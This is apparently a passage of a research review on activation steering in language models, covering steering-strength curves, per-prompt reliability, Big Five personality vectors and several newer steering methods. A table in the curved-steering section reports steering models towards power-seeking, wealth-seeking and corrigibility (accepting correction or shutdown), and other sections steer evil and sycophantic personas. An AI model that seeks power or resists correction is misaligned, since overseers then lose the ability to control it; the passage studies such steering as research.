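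*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) steered attitudes to risk by searching for the steering strength that would bring an agent's switching point in a lottery game to a chosen target. A higher switching point means more aversion to risk. Yap's single-author study used one model, and its result shows at most that one particular risk vector failed.

### Fifty behaviours and five moral foundations

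*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), a much broader study, also found that traits rise and then fall as steering strength increases. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B at strengths from 1 to 20 towards 50 behaviours, spanning personality traits, harmful tendencies such as deception, social roles such as pirate, writing styles and public figures. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for trait expression, coherence and relevance to the question. The experiment also appeared as *What Can We Actually Steer?*.

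On average, trait expression peaked at low to moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell as strength rose and approached zero at the highest strengths. A few behaviours, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering. Across all trials, steered replies averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence and 44 for relevance. When the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt instead, the averages were about 88 for coherence and 79 to 82 for relevance.

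Bas and Novak give conflicting evidence on which behaviours are easiest to steer. Their account of the response curves ranks social roles above personality traits, but their comparison with prompting gives personality traits an average score of 91 and social roles 67. Public figures such as Marie Curie did badly in both. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can change a model's manner but can't supply biographical facts.

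Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found nearly straight response curves instead. Moral foundations theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They estimated a difference-in-means vector for each foundation in 14 models, then steered the models while they answered a questionnaire based on the theory. In 68 of the 70 model-foundation pairs, a straight line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the ratings. The researchers chose the layer for each model by its response curve, which makes a good fit more likely.

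These two findings can describe different parts of the same curve, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. The logistic function from the first section is almost a straight line between refusal rates of 27% and 73%. Yu's models kept their general abilities up to a relative strength of 0.20, a push about a fifth as long as the activation itself. Bas and Novak's lowest strength, 1, moves an activation by the distance between the averages for the two sets of prompts, and their highest moves it 20 times as far.

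The studies also measured outcomes differently. Yu and colleagues calculated the average rating from the model's probabilities for the fixed answers, so a loss of coherence would barely show. Bas and Novak scored whole replies, which have to stay coherent for many tokens. As with stated confidence, a smooth rise in the average rating doesn't show that the model ever gives an intermediate rating the highest probability.

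Leaving out failed replies can hide a collapse in the same way. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), each increase in steering strength shifted an emotion score further. But at the highest strength, the researchers could extract an answer from only 72% of replies in one test and 77% in the other, and the scores cover only those replies.

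A steering strength that works in chat may not suit agent tasks. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared the strength needed for half the maximum effect in each setting. Agent tasks needed about 21% more strength than ordinary chat in Llama-3.1-8B, but about 37% less in one test on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Why single words peak and fade

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* gives a mathematical reason why some curves turn down and others don't. Under the reweighting rule of its simplified model, introduced in the first section, a token z with probability p(z) before steering has, at strength α, the probability

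p_α(z) = p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)e^(αM(z′)).

Here M(z) is the average log-probability of the token in contexts that express the target concept, minus the average in contexts that don't. The rate at which the token's log-probability changes is then

d log p_α(z) / dα = M(z) − M̄_α,

where M̄_α is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities.

A token gains probability as long as its association with the concept is above this average. But steering raises the average, because it shifts probability to strongly associated tokens. Most tokens therefore rise until the average exceeds their own association, and then fall. Only the tokens with the strongest association keep rising.

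Suppose the vocabulary has three words and we steer towards sadness. "The" has M = 0 and starts at a probability of 90%, "sad" has M = 1 and starts at 9%, and "despair" has M = 2 and starts at 1%.

| Strength | "the" | "sad" | "despair" | Either sad word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% | 86.7% |
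| 5 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% | 99.6% |

The word "sad" peaks at a steering strength of about 2.25, but sadness as a whole keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. A researcher who tracked only that word would wrongly conclude that steering past that point makes the model less sad.

Experiments on 11 language models mostly matched these predictions. As steering strength increased, the probability of individual words rose and then fell, while the share of replies that expressed the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve. In the exceptions, punctuation became the most likely next token and the text became incoherent. The simplified model leaves out a real network's normalisation steps, which keep activations at a roughly constant size. When the steering vector is far longer than the original activation, normalisation leaves almost nothing of the prompt, so the real network gives the same output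 whatever the prompt.

Bas and Novak's trait scores therefore probably fall because the text breaks down, not because the trait reverses. Their scoring may also have made this breakdown more visible than in the 11-model experiments, which recorded only whether a concept was present. A few repeated words might pass that test but score low as an expression of a personality.

The theory also explains why weak steering can add little error to a model's predictions. Near α = 0, the model's average error in predicting ordinary text grows with α², whereas the log-odds between two tokens shift in proportion to α. Halving α therefore halves the shift in log-odds but cuts the added error to about a quarter.

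### Why one strength helps some prompts and backfires on others

One reason is that models hold some answers more firmly than others before steering, so the same steering strength can change one answer and not another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models towards saying "I don't know" on 4,000 factual questions. They called a wrong answer uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts, and confident if it did so in at least four. Steering turned an extra 44%, 30% and 18% of uncertain errors into "I don't know" in the three models, but only 5%, 4% and 2% of confident ones.

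Steering moves some prompts the wrong way, which a different starting point can't explain. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about different behaviours. Steering made the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour.

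Two geometric properties predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference in activations for each pair of examples. Suppose half the pairs differ by (1, 3) and half by (1, −3). The average difference is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with each pair's difference, so steering along it moves activations in a direction that isn't close to any of them. The second is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector, measured as the distance between their averages divided by their spread.

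Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when no single coherent direction represents the behaviour. But when they built vectors for each behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, the vectors worked about equally well on average, even though their cosine similarities were as low as 0.07. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* adds that prompts with instructions or worked examples increased directional agreement but did not consistently improve steering. Agreement seems to indicate which behaviours are easy to steer, but raising it by changing the prompts doesn't make a difficult behaviour easier to steer.

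The link with separation seems to conflict with Bas and Novak's 50-behaviour study, which found no such link (the correlation was −0.045). Bas and Novak used the raw difference between the two groups, while Braun and colleagues divided it by the spread, and a large difference means little if the groups vary even more. This probably doesn't fully explain the conflict, because the raw differences in Braun's data also tended to be larger for the more steerable behaviours. The studies also measured success differently: Bas and Novak scored whole replies for the trait, while Braun and colleagues measured the change in the scores of two answers.

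Even when a behaviour is steerable on average, the effect on a single prompt can be hard to predict. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. For each prompt, they define an ideal steering vector from the prompt's activation to one that expresses the concept fluently. A steering vector averaged over many prompts points partly along this ideal vector and partly perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part brings in other concepts that overlap with the target.

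Suppose two prompts share the ideal push (1, 0, 0), and the steering vector is (1, 0.5, 0). The extra 0.5 might reinforce the target concept in one prompt and strengthen a competitor in the other. Gao and colleagues call the sideways directions that reinforce the target "sensitive sectors". The axis and the sideways plane form the cylinder. The angle around the axis determines which other concepts the push brings in, not how much of the trait is present, so the cylinder is not a cyclic representation.

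Gao and colleagues tested the idea with 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B. Removing the sideways part of the steering vector kept the text coherent at higher strengths, but the concept then needed more strength to appear. Pairs of prompts with similar ideal pushes did not respond to steering at more similar strengths than other pairs did (correlation −0.034). Gao and colleagues also prove that the ideal push and the steering vector are not enough to identify the sensitive sectors, because when there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same ideal push.

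The experiments support sideways interference better than they support a cylinder. The researchers chose an axis and a plane around each prompt and found that some angles helped and others hindered. Almost any smooth response would show that, since moving sideways usually helps in one direction and hurts in the opposite one. The proof shows only that individual outcomes can't be predicted from those two vectors alone, which is narrower than the claim that they are unpredictable. A method that also used the prompt's original activation or a trial run might do better.

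### The best direction for reading and for steering

Sadeghi and Becker's main question was whether the direction that best detects a trait is also the best one for changing it. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using a range of directions defined by

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how the activations vary within each class (true answers, for example), and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that separates the two classes well, and a large λ gives the plain difference in means.

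Suppose the average activations of the two classes differ by (1, 1), and activations within each class have a variance of 9 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The best probe has weights proportional to (1, 9), because the second coordinate is much less noisy. Steering along (1, 9) mostly changes the second coordinate, although the trait shifts both equally. If the model's behaviour also depends on the first coordinate, steering along the difference in means, (1, 1), should work better.

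To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each so that all changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and trait, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was. When they also varied the layer, this held in 59 of 60 combinations. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means when used as a probe.

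The best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference in means when steering truthfulness, but it steered sentiment about as well. For sentiment, a direction between the two had 27% to 56% more effect than the difference in means. Much of that advantage came from using different kinds of text to find the directions and to test them. When the texts matched, the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

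These results suggest a simpler explanation for why Yap's risk vector failed. Yap built every vector from probe weights and never tried the difference in means. The risk probe may have relied on coordinates that separate the prompts cleanly but have little influence on behaviour. If so, the difference in means might still steer the trait. The tool-use vector came from the same method, but it could have worked because probe weights can steer some traits well, as they did for sentiment.

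## Setting several traits precisely

Fine-grained control requires steering to move a trait to a chosen intermediate level, such as 3.5 out of 5 for extraversion, leave other traits such as agreeableness unchanged, and do both whatever the user asks. Many steering experiments don't test any of these requirements, because they push one trait as far as it will go and report the average effect.

Most work on controlling several traits uses the Big Five, psychology's standard set of personality traits. They are openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and moodiness).

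### Overlap among the Big Five directions

If two steering vectors overlap, adding one also adds some of the other. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) estimated a direction for each of five personality traits from texts showing a high or low level of it. The directions for openness and extraversion had a cosine similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.04 for conscientiousness and extraversion. Neuroticism had negative similarities with the other four traits, from −0.41 to −0.55. In each of four models, three principal components captured 93% to 96% of the variation among the five directions. For five perpendicular vectors of equal length, they would capture 60%, or 75% if the vectors' average is subtracted first.

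*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, found much less overlap. It compared three sets of traits in three model families using effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of vectors fills. The Big Five and Myers-Briggs vectors reached 97% to 99% of the maximum, and an ad hoc collection of traits reached 85%. Vectors can overlap substantially and still score high on this measure. By one common formula, the cosines above would score about 92%. Still, the two results differ, so the overlap probably depends on the texts and the method as well as the choice of traits.

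### Making the vectors perpendicular

Orthogonalisation replaces overlapping vectors with perpendicular ones. Take a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. The Gram-Schmidt method keeps a and subtracts from b the part that lies along a:

b − 0.6a = (0, 0.8).

It then rescales the result to (0, 1). The outcome depends on which vector comes first. A symmetric method avoids this by rotating both vectors away from each other by the same angle. Here that angle is 18.4°, so each new vector has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its original.

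Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested whether this makes the traits independent in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct with the original vectors and with five modified sets, while the models answered interview questions based on a Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini rated the replies from 1 to 5 on every trait. The table shows Llama's results with the symmetric method, which reduced the cosines between the vectors to zero. Each number is the average rating when steering towards the trait minus the average when steering away from it.

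| Steered trait | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.9 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.4 | 2.9 | −1.1 | 2.6 | −2.0 |
| Extraversion | 1.9 | −0.4 | 3.0 | 1.3 | −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 | −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | −1.4 | −2.5 | −1.6 | −3.1 | 3.3 |

The openness vector changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness. On average across the table, the steered trait moved by 3.1 points and the others by 2.2. A milder method, which left cosines of up to 0.53 between vectors, had almost the same average side effect, 2.3 points. Compared with the original vectors, the symmetric method reduced each vector's largest side effect by an average of 7% in Llama and 15% in Ministral. The workshop paper likewise found that Gram-Schmidt removed the geometric overlap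 but barely changed behaviour.

One reason is that the perpendicular vectors are still close to the originals. In Llama, they retained 83% to 94% of the original trait signal.

A more basic reason, as with refusal, is that perpendicular vectors can still affect the same behaviour. Suppose later layers turn an activation (x, y) into an openness of x + 0.8y and an extraversion of 0.8x + y. Adding (1, 0) raises openness by 1 and extraversion by 0.8, even though (1, 0) is perpendicular to the extraversion vector (0, 1). A vector leaves extraversion unchanged only if it is perpendicular to (0.8, 1), the weights that produce extraversion. Adding (1, −0.8) does this, but it raises openness by only 0.36. Raising openness by 1 in this direction takes a vector about 3.6 times as long as (1, 0), which is more likely to damage the text. None of the five modified sets uses these weights, because the sets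 are computed only from the steering vectors.

The coupling may also come from the text or the judge. In one example from *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, a model steered away from conscientiousness answers a question about an essay by complaining that it hates essays, that everyone fails and that its brain hurts. A judge would reasonably call that reply neurotic and disagreeable as well as careless. Similarly, in the table, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness rise together while neuroticism falls. Bhandari and colleagues describe this as movement along a broader social axis. Some Big Five traits are also correlated in people, so they might not be fully independent in a realistic personality.

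Two of their other conclusions are less secure. They report that Gram-Schmidt destroyed the meaning of some vectors, based on the finding that steering Llama towards conscientiousness lowered it by 3.0 points. But at least one vector had a signal retention of exactly −1.00, which suggests that the software reversed its sign, as routines for this calculation can do. They also conclude that orthogonalisation makes text less fluent, but their baseline comes from the earlier study, where steering moved openness by only 1.2 points instead of about 3.

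*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains the five vectors in sequence, accounting for how earlier vectors have already shifted the activations. The resulting vectors are almost perpendicular, which the paper presents as enabling independent control. Given the results above, low cosines alone are weak evidence of independent control. *PERSONA* (2026) instead combines conflicting traits into one vector that gives priority to whichever trait suits the situation, so trait levels vary between prompts by design.

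### Separating angle from length

Adding a vector to an activation changes both its direction and its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate the two. They write an activation x as a length r and a cosine c with the steering direction s, which has length 1. The rest of the activation's direction is v, also of length 1 and perpendicular to s:

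x = r(cs + √(1 − c²) v).

A fixed steering strength turns long activations less than short ones. For example, suppose the steering direction is s = (1, 0). The activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) both have a cosine of 0.6 with s, but the second is twice as long. Adding 5s raises the first cosine to 0.89 and the second only to 0.81. At the last token of a prompt, activation lengths typically varied by 6% to 9% in the Llama and Qwen models, but by 53% in Gemma 2 9B.

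Spherical steering instead chooses the final cosine, γ, and keeps the length:

y = r(γs + √(1 − γ²) v).

With γ = 0.8, (3, 4) becomes (4, 3). Another method reaches the same cosine by adding an amount of s that varies by activation. Here it adds 2.33s, giving (5.33, 4). The two results point in the same direction, but (5.33, 4) is a third longer and keeps the original second coordinate.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes worked almost equally well on the original activations and on activations rescaled to length 1, while probes that saw only the length did little better than guessing. The angle therefore carries the information about these concepts.

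Length mainly affected whether the text stayed coherent. At γ = 0.7, making the activation 20% longer reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8, while the steered behaviour changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strong turn at fixed length shrinks the part of the activation that represents everything else. In the example, the second coordinate shrinks from 4 to 3 when the length is fixed.

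Preserving an activation's length is not enough to keep steering stable. Restoring the original length after adding a fixed amount of s hardly changed the results. Rotating every activation by a fixed angle also preserved the length, but gave much higher perplexity at large angles.

These results show how to intervene with less damage, but they don't show that the concepts have curved representations. A rotation follows an arc whatever the shape of the representation, and linear probes could still decode all the concepts. The angle also doesn't fix the level of behaviour, because the model can respond differently to two prompts at the same angle.

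### Steering along a curve

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, argue that steering should bend to follow the activations. Their method uses kernel principal component analysis, which finds principal components after adding products of the original coordinates, such as squares. It works in five steps:

1. Fit 20 new coordinates to activations from examples with and without the trait.
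2. Average each group in these coordinates, and take the direction from one average to the other.
3. For each token the model generates, convert its activation to the new coordinates and move it along this direction.
4. Convert the result back to an ordinary activation, which is only possible approximately.
5. Add back whatever part of the original activation the 20 coordinates could not represent.

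A straight step in the new coordinates can be a curved step in the original ones, with a size that depends on where it starts. For instance, if a new coordinate is the square of an old one, adding 3 to the new coordinate moves the old one from 1 to 2, but from 4 to only about 4.4.

The table compares this method with adding a difference-in-means vector in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct, a small Microsoft model. The first four rows show the largest rise, in percentage points, in the probability of the target answer to multiple-choice questions. Corrigibility here means willingness to accept correction or shutdown. The last four rows show the rise in the score out of 100 that another model gave to free-text replies.

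| Behaviour | Phi: straight / curved | Llama: straight / curved |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.6 / 25.4 | 14 / 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 / 6.7 | 15 / 28 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 / 14.9 | 16 / 47 |
| Corrigibility | 2.1 / 93.4 | 21 / 17 |
| Humour | 85 / 75 | 54.9 / 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 / 100 | 85.7 / 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 / 90 | 41.4 / 37.9 |
| Sadness | 85 / 100 | 15.4 / 19.5 |

Curved steering had the larger effect in seven of the eight comparisons on safety-related behaviours. On the four free-text traits, it did worse on three in Llama, while in Phi it did better on two, worse on one and the same on one. A strength of 1 means something different in the new coordinates, so the comparison would be more convincing if both methods changed unrelated text by the same amount, as in Sadeghi and Becker's tests.

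Raval and colleagues offer direct evidence of curvature, but their measure is flawed. They trained autoencoders to compress activations into a few numbers, then divided the length of the shortest path between two activations by the straight-line distance between their compressed versions. They treat ratios well above 1 as a sign of curvature. But the path length is in the units of the original activations and the straight-line distance is in the units of the compressed space, so if the autoencoder shrinks everything tenfold, a straight line gets a ratio of 10.

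The gains may come from the varying step size instead. One test in Llama compared how far the method moved each activation with how far that activation was from its paired example of the target behaviour. The correlation between the two distances was 0.38 to 0.54 for the three safety-related behaviours where curved steering did better, −0.42 for corrigibility, where it did worse, and 0 to 0.14 for the free-text traits. Eight behaviours in one model are too few to be conclusive, but straight-line steering with a different strength for each activation might achieve much of the same gain.

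The training data for the free-text traits also have no examples for the middle of this path, because Raval and colleagues kept only neutral replies rated 5 to 20 and strong ones rated 90 to 100. The curves for weekdays and numerical estimates, by contrast, ran through averages for known intermediate values.

### Three attention heads for six personas

Other researchers keep straight-line steering but choose a narrower target. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones. For each attention head, they computed the difference between its mean outputs with and without the persona, then measured how much this contributed to the difference for the whole attention layer. The same three heads stood out for all six personas, in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B.

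They then compared steering these three heads with steering the residual stream and other parts of the layer. They scored each method by the average trait rating it could reach while coherence stayed above 80 out of 100. Each model was tested in 12 cases, six strengthening a persona and six suppressing one. Steering the three heads scored highest in 11 cases in Qwen and nine in Llama. For strengthening humour in Qwen, it scored 60.7, compared with 17.8 for the usual residual-stream method. The exceptions in Llama all involved strengthening harmful personas.

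Izawa and colleagues attribute the gain to where they intervene. But in these two models, the attention layer multiplies the heads' outputs by fixed weights and adds the result to the residual stream. Adding a constant to the outputs of three heads is therefore the same as adding a particular vector to the residual stream just after that layer. The gain comes from using a cleaner vector, which omits the contributions of other heads and earlier layers, so it is not evidence of a curved representation.

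All six personas depend on the same three heads, so steering one persona could easily affect another. The experiment did not measure this. In the larger models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B, heads of this kind appeared in several layers, so it may be harder to control personas through only a few heads.

The study also measured side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge commonly used for this purpose. For five of the six personas, scores changed by less than 0.5% even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. A stable MMLU score is therefore poor evidence that steering has left the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

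### Selected features for the Big Five

In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for individual sparse-autoencoder latents that control a trait. They wrote pairs of sentences describing opposite behaviour in the same situation, and kept latents that were active much more often for one behaviour than the other. They then steered an 8-billion-parameter model with each of these latents at strengths from −5 to 5. A language model judged the replies, and they kept only latents whose effect rose or fell steadily with strength.

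Selecting latents this way is sensible for finding a usable control, but it can't show that personality traits are scalars, because it removed every latent with an irregular response. The steering also moves activations in a straight line along the latent's direction.

On a personality questionnaire, steering with the selected latents could generally raise or lower each trait while the model still gave mostly valid answers. With difference-in-means vectors, the model failed to give valid answers to about 20% of the conscientiousness and extraversion questions, and the neuroticism vector left it producing almost no meaningful output. But the comparison used only one steering strength for each method, ±5 for the latents and ±2 for the vectors, so weaker steering with the vectors might have disrupted the answers less.

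The latents also changed social skills. Raising extraversion improved teamwork but impaired attention to detail, and raising openness improved creativity but weakened responsibility. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) found similar gains and losses at strengths of ±1. Zhang and colleagues see these changes as a sign that the latents represent real traits, because people with those traits show similar strengths and weaknesses, but the changes are side effects for a developer who wants to change only one thing.

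### Reaching a level and holding it

The table shows what each main study tested.

| Method | Chosen level | Other traits | Across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular vectors | High and low only | All other Big Five traits | Average effect |
| Separate angle and length | Four target angles, but no target behaviour | Perplexity and general ability | Same angle for every token |
| Curved steering | Largest shift only | Not tested | Average effect |
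| Three attention heads | Many strengths, but no target level | Coherence and general ability | Neutral and persona prompts |
| Selected latents | Steady response from −5 to 5 | Social skills | Average effect |

None of them set a target such as 3.5 out of 5 and measured how close the replies came. Miao and Ungar's method for stated confidence, which looks up the strength that gives a target rating on average, could be adapted for personality. This would require trait scores to change steadily with steering strength, and there is some evidence that they do. In small Llama models, *The Steerable Self* found that adding a vector shifted the Big Five traits most consistently in both directions, while probe directions and ablation were unreliable. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) reports diminishing returns at high strength for all five traits, and notes that it tuned for only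 one trait at a time.

Some trait levels may be out of reach because of where the model starts. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) steered 53 traits in two models. In one model, the rating for exaggeration rose by 42 points on average, while the rating for respectfulness fell by 1.6. The traits that barely moved were mostly ones the model already showed strongly. But a low starting point doesn't guarantee a large effect. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Ministral had the minimum neuroticism rating of 1 without steering, and steering towards the trait raised it only to 2.

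Evidence on whether steering holds across prompts is mixed. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality descriptions in the prompt consistently overrode Big Five steering vectors. Izawa and colleagues could suppress a persona specified in the system prompt, though they used different traits and could increase the steering strength until coherence suffered.

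As with stated confidence, the average rating can be on target even when every reply misses it, so the spread of ratings matters too. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* reports that in Llama, the variance of extraversion ratings fell from 1.52 without steering to 0.44 with steering towards extraversion. But the average also rose from 2.7 to 4.5 on a scale that ends at 5, which leaves much less room for variation. A test of fine control would have to report the variance at a target near the middle of the scale.
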